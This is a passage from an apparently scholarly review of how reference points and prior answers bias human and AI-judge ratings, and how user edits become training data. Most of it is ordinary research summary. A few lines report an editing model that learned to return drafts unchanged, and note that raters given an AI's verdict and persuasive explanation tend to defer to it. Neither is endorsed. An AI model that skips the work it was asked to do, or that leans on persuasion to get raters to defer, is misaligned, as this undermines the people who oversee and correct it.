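The order of the codecs stayed the same in the standard test, but not in MUSHRA-1S, a version in which listeners rate one system at a time beside a fixed reference and calibration sample. In that version, Stablecodec scored below another codec, ESC, with the poorer calibration sample and above it with the better one. Lechler and Balić reproduced the first result. They suspect that the poorer sample's particular faults caused it, but Stablecodec also scored lower when listeners had no reference or calibration sample, so the cause remains unclear.

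Labels may affect the bottom of the scale as well as the top. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) reports that one group of listeners gave muffled recordings much lower scores when the recordings served as calibration samples than when they appeared among other muffled recordings. The researchers attribute this to training that had mentioned "anchors", the audio engineers' word for calibration samples. A contrast effect could also have contributed, since the listeners compared the muffled recordings with different recordings in the two cases.

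Synthetic speech has no agreed calibration sample. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) says that, for this reason, no true MUSHRA test exists for it. Filtering out high frequencies imitates a fault of poor codecs, but a speech system may pronounce every sound clearly and still stress the wrong word.

### Consistency from a scoresheet

Varadhan and colleagues also tried to make ratings more consistent by telling listeners what to listen for. Twenty listeners in each language rated liveliness, voice quality and rhythm from 0 to 100 and counted specific faults. A formula then took the average of the three ratings and subtracted

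- 25 points for each skipped word
- 10 for each severe pronunciation mistake
- 5 for each mild pronunciation mistake, unnatural pause or change of speed, digital artefact, or sudden change in energy

A sample rated 85, 90 and 95, with one mild mispronunciation and one artefact, would score 80. Listeners could revise their ratings if the result seemed wrong, but did so in only 1.3% of cases.

The scoresheet reduced the average standard deviation by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. Listeners in that test still had a labelled reference, but another 20 listeners in each language used the scoresheet without one.

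| Version of the test | Hindi: human lead over best system | Hindi: average standard deviation | Tamil: human lead over best system | Tamil: average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 16.5 | 20.3 | 13.8 | 17.8 |
| Unlabelled | 7.6 | 21.0 | 2.1 | 17.8 |
| Labelled, with scoresheet | 15.3 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| Unlabelled, with scoresheet | 3.0 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 10.7 |

Even when the human recording was not labelled, the scoresheet reduced the spread of scores by about 54% in Hindi and 40% in Tamil. Evaluators can therefore make scores much more consistent without telling listeners which recording is human.

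In Tamil, the labelled scoresheet test separated the top two systems by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 in the standard test, which suggests that the scoresheet didn't reduce the spread merely by compressing all the scores. The method takes nearly twice as long, and it didn't significantly reduce the spread in a later English test with 30 listeners. The human recordings' lead did shrink again in that test, from 9.4 points to 1.1, when the researchers added the scoresheet and removed the label at the same time.

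The formula also settles questions on which listeners disagree. When the survey asked participants to choose between a system with an excellent voice that mispronounced two words and one with an average voice that made no mistakes, 56% chose the excellent voice and 33% chose the average one. If both mistakes were severe, the formula would deduct 20 points for them, but only 10 for a voice-quality rating of 70 instead of 100, so it would rank the majority's choice second. Varadhan and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights to the use, with more weight on liveliness and rhythm for audiobooks, but changing the weights could change the winner.

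## Answering first, or seeing the model's answer first

In a listening test, the researchers choose the reference recording. In many other rating tasks, the baseline is whichever answer comes first. A developer who needs labels for a batch of messages can ask people to correct a model's labels, or have them label the messages themselves before seeing the model's labels. People end up with the same two answers either way, but the order affects which one they use as the baseline.

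### Suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the first approach in a pre-registered experiment with 410 people. In the main task, participants read quotations from group conversations about health and vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism", each one contained. Reasonable people could disagree about many of the themes. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form.

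The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per annotation without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels. The groups with labels also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some of the difference. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but their failure rate on built-in comprehension checks didn't change significantly.

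Annotators who saw GPT-4's labels also accepted most of them. Panels that worked without help chose 40% of GPT-4's labels, while panels that saw the labels chose 81% to 87%. All five annotators agreed on only 8% of GPT-4's labels without help, compared with 38% when the form already highlighted them. One theme, "Basing decisions on data", went from 4 quotations to 19 when annotators saw a plain list of labels. A health department that used the assisted labels to learn why people got vaccinated could reach a different conclusion than it would from the unassisted ones.

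Grading a model against labels that people made after seeing its suggestions is circular. Suppose two models each look for one theme in seven quotations. Model X marks quotations 3, 4, 5 and 6, and model Y marks 1, 2, 3 and 7. People working without help mark 1, 2, 3 and 4. People who see X's suggestions add quotation 5, which X marked, and leave out quotation 1, which X didn't.

| Gold answer | Quotations marked | X's F1 | Y's F1 |
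|---|---|---|---|
| People without suggestions | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| People who saw X's suggestions | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Neither model has changed its labels, but X now beats Y.

In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who worked without help and 0.79 against labels from people who saw its suggestions as a plain list. On the same comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.44 and 0.79. GPT-4's largest gain was on the theme "Health Education & Support", where its F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Some of these gains may be deserved, since a suggestion can point out a theme that most annotators missed. But the experiment had no independent standard for judging how many of the changed labels were improvements.

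Schroeder and colleagues also warn that annotators will agree more whenever they all see the same suggestions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are good.

### Correcting a parser's output

To find out whether suggestions can change which system wins, researchers need to score each system against labels that people made with its rival's help. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) did this with parsers, which are programs that identify which word each word in a sentence depends on and how the two are related. Their annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and five months of annotation experience.

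The students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an annotation from scratch and a second student corrected it. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected the output of the RBG parser. The correctors didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the draft. The three corrected versions of each sentence's annotation served as gold answers. The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser matched both the dependency and the relation in the gold answer.

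| Source of the draft behind the gold answer | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers are nearly tied when a person wrote the draft, but each scores three or four points higher than the other when the draft was its own output. The parsers' outputs are the same in every row, so the draft biased the comparison. Both parsers also scored higher against corrections of the other parser's output than against the human-based gold answer, probably because they made some of the same choices and the correctors did not change them.

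The fifth student then compared the gold answers wherever they differed, without knowing the source of each. These judges preferred the human-based version in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of annotation. They preferred it in 74% to 85% of cases where a corrector had approved a choice that only one of the parsers had made, but in only 52% to 58% where both parsers had made the same choice. Developers could therefore run two parsers and have people annotate from scratch wherever the parsers disagree, since that is where an approved suggestion is most likely to be worse than a person's own answer.

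The human-based gold answer isn't free of anchoring either. Its correctors also started from a draft, and they agreed with about 95% of it. The experiment therefore compares the influence of a person's draft with the influence of a program's draft. It can't show what the correctors would have written without a draft.

An earlier project reached a more favourable conclusion about machine drafts. The Penn Treebank project, which built a large collection of annotated English, reported in 1993 that people who corrected a program's part-of-speech tags were faster, more consistent and more accurate than people who tagged from scratch. The gain in consistency would be less impressive if it came from annotators leaving the same mistakes uncorrected.

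### Effort, trust and knowledge

People might accept a suggestion because it has changed their opinion, or because rejecting it is more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied how much work rejecting a suggestion took. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure presented as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. To reject a figure, half the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

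Participants rejected fewer figures when they had to supply a replacement, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

Attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey on the subject. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, nor did starting with three correct suggestions rather than three wrong ones.

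People's knowledge of the task probably mattered too. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Suggestions may therefore do the most harm when raters know the least about what they are checking. But every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors people would have caught by reading the tables themselves.

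### Radiologists who commit to a reading

An obvious remedy is to make people answer before they see the model's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool gave a probability for every finding and put a red flag beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw these together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their reading first, and could then look at the AI's output and revise.

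| | Saw the AI's reading at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged findings they marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Agreement between radiologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Share of X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The rows showing results when the AI was right or wrong cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the correct answer is most certain for those findings. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters.

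The radiologists who answered first took less of the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. They were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong and less accurate when it was right. On these figures, seeing the AI's reading from the start would give higher accuracy if the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time. That break-even point is very rough, because both accuracy differences are small compared with their margins of error.

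The flags give better evidence that the AI's reading influenced the radiologists. A finding that the AI rates at 59% is almost as likely to be present as one it rates at 61%, but only the second gets a flag. Radiologists who saw the flags at once were 24 percentage points more likely to mark a finding as present just above the cut-off than just below it. Among those who answered first, the gap was only 11 points, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

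Even the second group's 11-point jump is surprisingly large, because its members revised only 70 of their 10,560 readings after seeing the flags. That is equal to about 5% of the readings on which they had disagreed with the AI. Something other than the flags, such as which X-rays fell on either side of the cut-off, probably produced part of the jump in both groups. The 13-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the extra influence of seeing a flag at the start.

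This influence came almost entirely from less urgent problems. For findings that needed immediate care, radiologists in the two groups agreed with the flags about equally often, perhaps because they looked harder before deciding. Answering first didn't noticeably lengthen the task, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected it to. But the study had only 19 participants, whose speeds varied widely, so it can't rule out a moderate delay.

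Other experiments have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite three, all with members of the public rather than experts. Answering first reduced reliance on wrong AI advice in one, slightly improved predictions in another, and had no detectable effect in the third, which was their own.

### Why people hold on to their own answer

The radiologists' reluctance to revise fits a well-known pattern in how people take advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call it egocentric discounting, which means giving someone else's opinion less weight than one's own. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measures it with the formula

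weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight on advice is 0 if people ignore it, 1 if they adopt it completely, and 0.5 if they settle halfway between it and their own first answer. One question in the experiment was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose someone first says 1905 and then hears that another student said 1830. The average weight in the experiment, 0.27, would move the estimate to about 1885. A weight of 0.5 would move it to 1867 or 1868, within two years of the correct answer, 1869.

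Thirty students answered 15 such questions, and 28 of them gave the advice an average weight below 0.5. The advice still made their answers more accurate, though less than it could have. People who knew more gave advice less weight, and advice had less influence the further it was from the person's own estimate. Yaniv reports that in the experiments from 2000, people noticed whether advice was good or poor but discounted both.

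Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but usually not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that an adviser loses a good reputation more easily than they gain one. If the same is true of AI advisers, a few visible mistakes could lead raters to dismiss a model that is usually right.

*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) tested whether the damage comes from making people state an opinion. Students estimated the calories in various foods. Some gave their own estimate, read five other people's, and then gave a final answer. Others read six people's estimates without being told what the food was, so they couldn't form an opinion of their own.

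The students who didn't know the food were more accurate. Their average error was 66 calories, compared with 76 for those who gave their own estimate first, and who kept it unchanged about half the time. A simple average of the six estimates would have been more accurate than either group, with an error of about 55. In a second experiment nobody had to state a first estimate, and the results were almost identical. Just knowing the name of the food was apparently enough for people to form a view and favour the advice that agreed with it.

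Raters probably also form their own answer when they read a question before seeing two answers to it. That answer will partly shape their judgments even if the developer never asks for it. The developer can't avoid this by hiding the question, because raters need it to tell whether either answer is good.

Writing an answer may still strengthen the effect, because people tend to overvalue things they have made. Norton, Mochon and Ariely named this the IKEA effect in 2012, after experiments in which people valued their own flat-pack boxes and amateur origami more than others did. The rater's own answer isn't one of the options, so fondness for it can change the verdict only by making the rater favor whichever output resembles it.

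Since raters' own attempts differ, a large panel can cancel out part of this bias. Those differences also lower agreement between raters, as they did among the radiologists who answered first. A panel can't cancel out a misconception if most of its members share it, as they might with the common belief that fridges dry bread out.

### Reviewers who learn that they were wrong

Asking people for an early answer would be a serious mistake if they always held on to it. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people hold on to their first answer in a randomised trial with 108 computer scientists, all doctoral students or graduates. They reviewed an invented paper whose main result appeared in an animated chart. Half of the reviewers saw the animation, which showed an improvement of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. For the other half, the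 chart froze on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02.

After these reviewers had submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise their scores. If they were anchored to their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the reviewers who had seen the working chart from the start.

| Average score | Frozen chart, first score | Same reviewers, revised score | Working chart from the start |
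|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evidence for the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Neither measure showed significant anchoring (p = 0.61 for both). The result is fairly convincing for the evidence score. Before the revision, a randomly chosen reviewer with the working chart had a 64% chance of giving a higher score than one with the frozen chart, counting ties as half. After the revision, the chance was 49% (95% confidence interval 38% to 59%). This interval excludes 64%, so the reviewers had clearly moved away from their first scores.

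The result for the overall score is less clear. The chance was 59% before the revision and 50% after it, with an interval of 40% to 61%. Since the interval includes the original 59%, the trial can't rule out that reviewers stayed anchored on the score that matters most for acceptance. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers with the frozen chart changed their overall score. Reviewers who had little confidence in their judgment also ended up about half a point lower than their counterparts, but with 13 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

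The reviewers had an easier task than the radiologists in one respect, because they saw a new fact and could work out for themselves how it affected the paper's case. The radiologists saw only a probability and a flag, without reasons. If Yaniv and Kleinberger are right that people discount advice because they can't see what supports it, evidence should change minds more than a verdict alone does. The reviewers also had no pride to protect, since the fault wasn't theirs.

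### Teams of human and AI raters

Research on rating teams gives this idea some support. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. Without help, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

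People still did better than the AI on 280 sentences where it had little confidence, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues then tried ten kinds of AI assistance for the raters. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and the passages the AI had selected, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

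As raters became more skilled, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had given a similar warning earlier that year, that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

Deferring to a model can make a panel less accurate even if it makes each member more accurate. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right about 84% of the time. If they all adopt the suggestions of a model that is right 80% of the time, each rater improves, but the panel's accuracy falls to 80% because its members now make the same mistakes.

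Raters make some of the same mistakes even when they haven't seen a model's answer. If the fact-checkers' errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, but the actual figure was 80.6%. Copying the AI would have made the panel more accurate overall but less accurate on the 280 difficult sentences, so it matters whether a developer can tell in advance where the model is weak.

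None of this work covers the comparisons between two answers that are used to train a reward model. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), research on human decisions with AI widely uses a three-stage design in which people make a prediction, see AI advice and then decide. No published experiment seems to have used this design to collect preferences for training by having raters answer a prompt themselves before they compare two model answers.

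Researchers could run a simple experiment that randomly assigns raters to write their own answer first or go straight to the comparison, and gives both groups the same pairs. They could then compare which answers each group prefers, how often raters within each group agree and, for pairs that experts have also judged, how accurate the raters are. The advice experiments can't replace this one, because their participants weigh the model's answer against their own. When raters instead compare two model answers, being attached to their own answer gives them no reason to favour either, unless one is closer to what they wrote.

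### Judges that see an earlier verdict

Language-model judges can have either kind of baseline. The Arena-Hard-Auto judge writes its own answer before it compares two responses. Other judges see someone else's verdict first, often by accident. For example, a program may send a rejected answer back for revision, then leave the old score in the prompt when it asks the judge to score the revised answer.

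In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt contained either no history, a note that the text was a revision, or a note with an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. The models could not detect that the score was random, and a real earlier score could have been useful evidence of quality.

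Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the full history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while two of the three Llama models barely changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. All eight models are older and their results varied widely, so the results are a poor guide to how newer models behave.

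It isn't clear that this is anchoring in the usual sense, where a judgment moves towards a particular number. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 when the prompt included no history, 4.80 when it described the text as a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score. Changing that earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 barely affected the first digit of the new one. The model may have been responding to the information that the text had failed before. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27, as anchoring would predict.

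The drop may not affect a ranking if every answer has the same history. But in a system that revises rejected answers, only the revisions have an earlier score. Suppose GPT-4.1 would give a revised answer 4.3 and a rival's first attempt 4.1 if it saw no history for either. The average drop of 0.41 would lower the revision's score to 3.89, below both the rival's score and the pass mark. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies a related "reference answer score bias", in which something in the prompt besides the answer also changes the judge's score.

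Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels, using 441 messages from a company's system for checking marketing campaigns. People had sorted each message into one of three categories, and an older model had misclassified about half of the messages. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages again.

Of the 222 messages that the older model had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 labelled 48 (21.6%) correctly when it saw no history and 25 (11.3%) when it saw the wrong label. This drop is the basis for the paper's statement that an earlier label blocks 48% of corrections. Telling GPT-4.1 only that it was looking at a revision made little difference, so the drop came from the rest of the history, which included the label.

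For the other 219 messages, the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly with no history, but it switched to the wrong label for 17, or about 10%. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

Instructions to ignore the history had mixed results. On the 219 messages, a warning that the history must not influence the judgment removed the average loss of accuracy, although GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label in 7 of the 163 cases it otherwise judged correctly. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary, the same warning didn't reduce the drop, and asking it to reason through each criterion first increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Developers can avoid the problem more reliably by leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend wherever the judge doesn't need it.

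## Edits turned into preference pairs

Someone who corrects a model's draft produces a new text and a judgment that it is better than the draft, and developers can train on both. Users of writing assistants and coding tools make such corrections every day for their own purposes, so the data cost developers very little. The draft is the baseline because the editor weighs each change against the existing text.

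### Three ways to learn from an edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe the process formally. A model receives a context x, such as a request for an email, and drafts a response y. The user changes y to y′, or leaves it alone, in which case y′ = y. A developer can then use the edit in three ways:

- as a target to imitate, by training the model to make y′ more likely in context x
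- as a pairwise comparison that y′ won and y lost
- as a cost equal to the edit distance between y and y′, meaning the number of words or word fragments the user inserted, deleted or replaced

Training a model to imitate the edited version y′ makes sense only if y′ is good, while treating the edit as a preference pair requires only that y′ is better than the original draft y. Using the distance between y and y′ as a penalty makes sense if users change bad drafts more than good ones.

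For the comparisons, Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without building a separate reward model. The penalty for each pair is the Bradley-Terry penalty, −log P(y′ beats y), with each response's score defined as

s(y) = β × log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the model being trained, π_ref(y) is its probability under a saved copy of the original model, and β is a constant. Training therefore makes y′ more likely relative to y than it was at the start.

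### Why editors stop early

Editing takes effort, so people don't always write the best answer they can think of. A simple model is that the editor chooses the text z that maximises

quality(z) − c × distance(y, z)

where c is the effort of changing one word, measured in points of quality.

Suppose a model answers the bread question with "The fridge dries bread out, so keep it in a bag on the counter." The editor could correct the stated cause by changing eight words. A better answer would explain what happens to the starch and use that to say when to freeze a loaf, but the editor would have to change 40 words to write it.

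| Text | Quality | Words changed | Value to the editor if c = 0.04 | If c = 0.1 | If c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Corrected draft | 7 | 8 | 6.68 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| New answer | 9 | 40 | 7.4 | 5 | −3 |

An editor with c = 0.1 corrects the draft instead of writing the new answer, which is two points better. An editor with c = 0.3 leaves the factual mistake in place. Only the editor with c = 0.04 writes the best answer.

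A different draft can change the result even if the editor's taste stays the same. Suppose the editor with c = 0.1 gets a clumsy draft of quality 4 that already discusses starch. This draft is 12 words from the new answer and 40 from the corrected one. The new answer is now worth 7.8 and the corrected one 3, so the editor writes the new answer, and the final text is better even though the draft was worse.

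If the editor changes the draft y to z, the gain in quality must be at least c × distance(y, z), so z is better than y by the editor's standards. It is also at least as good as any other text the editor considered and could have reached with the same effort or less. A text farther from the draft may be better still, so the edit shows only a local improvement. If the editor leaves the draft unchanged, we can conclude only that no change was worth the effort.

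*Interactive Text Generation* (2023) used a similar idea to simulate users. The simulated user has a target text but can make only a fixed number of single-word edits, so its effort is capped rather than penalized. It can make all the edits at the start or spread them over several rounds. If it spreads them out, the model can do some of the rewriting between rounds, so the same number of user edits might move the text farther from the first draft.

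Studies of real editors show that the amount of editing is hard to interpret. In a blind test reported in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), raters edited only 37 of 150 machine-translated segments from German into English. They judged the others good enough, but may still have seen things to improve. *DivEMT* (2022) calls unedited sentences "error-less". For Google Translate, the share of unedited sentences was about 25% in some target languages and 3% in others, and it also varied between translators. The amount of editing correlated poorly with automatic measures of translation quality.

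Fluent writing may also discourage edits. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who didn't know where an abstract came from changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, mainly because of properties of the text such as readability. A developer who penalizes drafts by edit distance could therefore reward a smooth draft over a clumsier one with better content.

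### Choosing between the three signals

Misra and colleagues prove that the best use of an edit depends partly on how much users improve the draft. They assume that a user has at least a probability γ of writing the ideal response, whatever the draft. If γ is 0.3, a round of edits closes at least 30% of the gap between the model's range of responses and the ideal one. A model that imitates the edits perfectly could still have the other 70% of the gap to close, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

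The editor in the bread example violates this assumption. When c = 0.1 and the editor is given the first draft, the editor has zero chance of writing the best answer, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that imitation closes any of the gap.

The guarantee for preference learning doesn't weaken as γ gets smaller, but it requires drafts and edits varied enough to distinguish good policies from bad ones, and users who favour changes in the right direction. For example, if the ideal policy is three times as likely to produce y′ as y, a user must be three times as likely to change y to y′ as to change y′ to y. Under this assumption, the pairs fit the Bradley-Terry model, with a response's score falling as its expected editing cost rises. Learning from the editing cost itself needs the least data when the other two conditions fail, the cost is easy to predict, and the original model already produces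 good responses often enough.

To test imitation and preference learning, Misra and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write summaries and emails. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user by editing these drafts to fit a hidden list of preferences, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". Strong users edited for every preference on the list, while weak users edited for a random subset of them. Each kind of user produced 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails.

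The trained models then wrote 200 responses for strong users. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
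| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better with strong users' summaries than with weak users'. DPO beat imitation whenever the edits came from weak users, but on strong users' summaries it did worse than no training. DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut the repetitions before scoring.

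Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries but barely improved emails with weak users' edits. The switching method tries each trained model and gradually shifts towards the one whose drafts need the least editing. Misra and colleagues recommend it because it had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method, but it effectively tied with the combined loss (0.159 compared with 0.161). They didn't test learning from the amount of editing, because it was difficult to implement.

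The weak users are also easier to learn from than people who save effort. They skip preferences at random, so every preference appears somewhere in thousands of edits. An editor who weighs effort against quality always skips the improvements that take a lot of work, so a larger dataset won't reveal them. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human editors to future work.

### Pairs that differ only where the fault lies

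Edits can show more clearly than ordinary comparisons why one answer is preferred, because an edited answer and its draft may differ in only a few words. Two independently written answers may differ in facts, wording, length and order, and a rater's choice doesn't show which difference mattered.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (*RLHF-V*, 2023) used preference pairs made from edits to reduce hallucinations in a model that describes images. They divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into what people prefer, superficial habits that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. Correcting only the false passages should remove most of the last two from that difference.

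Annotators corrected about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Yu and colleagues then trained the model with a version of DPO that gives each corrected word five times the weight of an unchanged one. In a 60-word response with six corrected words, those six words would make up 36% of the total weight instead of 10%.

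They had also fine-tuned the model on an existing set of questions about images. Human annotators checked responses to 146 test prompts at different stages:

| Model | Responses with any hallucination | Responses with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned on image questions only | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| Also trained on corrections, ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% |
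| Also trained on corrections, weighted DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The corrections account for half of the overall improvement and all of the improvement on objects. The extra weight had little effect, since the difference of two percentage points is only three responses.

Yu and colleagues also report that 200 of their corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as 2,000 ordinary comparisons. This is weaker evidence for edits than it seems, because the comparisons came from another project, and differences in prompts and drafts, as well as in the kind of feedback, may have affected the result.

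Developers still face the problem that Yu and colleagues tried to solve. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) criticises newer reinforcement-learning methods for giving one reward to a whole response when often only a small part of it is hallucinated.

The advantage also depends on how developers train on the edits. In DPO, the text before the first change has the same probability in both versions, so it cancels out. In imitation training, nothing cancels out, so the model also trains on all the words the editor kept, most of which a model wrote.

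In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to edit responses by imitating human edits of 14,461 responses. The model left about 30% of new drafts unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear faults. They suspect that it had learned to copy because human editors had kept most of the words in each draft. They then built a reward model from pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either an unchanged draft or a bad edit. After further training against this reward model, the editing model stopped returning drafts unchanged.

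In HelpSteer3, three to five annotators wrote feedback on each response, and the researchers gave the human editors the three sets of comments that agreed most. This makes an unchanged draft easier to interpret, because the annotators had already said what was wrong with it.

Some editors ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they thought were needed. These bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits to the same responses lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting text is easier than writing it. The effort c is therefore probably lower for deletions than for additions, and a model trained on these edits could learn to leave things out.

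The researchers removed responses that most annotators had called "perfectly helpful" or "not helpful", reasoning that the former needed no edits and the latter a complete rewrite. This is a sensible way to get clean edits, but it also removes many of the cases where the best answer is far from the draft, so a model can't learn much about them from the remaining data.

### Professional writers and model prose

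There is more room to disagree about literary style than about whether an object is in a picture. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 trained creative writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits, rewriting or deleting passages and labelling each fault as one of seven types, such as cliché or awkward wording.

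Most of the edits were local. About 74% replaced a passage with one of similar length, 18% mainly deleted text and only 8% mainly added it. Excluding deletions, 70% of the edits kept roughly the same meaning by an automatic measure, though the researchers admit that their cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. The writers earned a fixed $100 for 25 paragraphs, so extra effort brought no extra pay. The interface also had them fix individual passages, so the pattern doesn't show how they would have edited without that constraint.

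Drafts that writers rated higher needed fewer changes, but the correlation between rating and edit distance was only −0.31. Three writers who edited the same 50 paragraphs also differed in how much they changed, with one averaging 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. A developer who scored drafts by edit distance would give the same draft different scores depending on who edited it.

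Rankings by twelve of the writers confirmed that the edits were improvements. For each of 200 paragraphs, three writers ranked three versions without knowing how they differed. Nobody saw a paragraph they had already edited.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited by a writer | 1.50 |
| Edited by a language model | 1.99 |
| Original draft | 2.51 |

This is good evidence that y′ usually beats y, and it doesn't depend on editors judging their own work. But all three versions came from the same draft. The researchers based every writing prompt on a published human paragraph but left that paragraph out of the ranking, so the results can't show whether a fresh start would have beaten the edited version.

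In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), the same team trained reward models for writing quality on 1,000 of 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs. The best model agreed with human preferences an average of 74.3% of the time across five test sets, while GPT-4o, given no examples, agreed 40.9% of the time. When the researchers applied a writer's edits one at a time, each edit raised the median score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale, even though the model had trained only on fully edited and unedited paragraphs.

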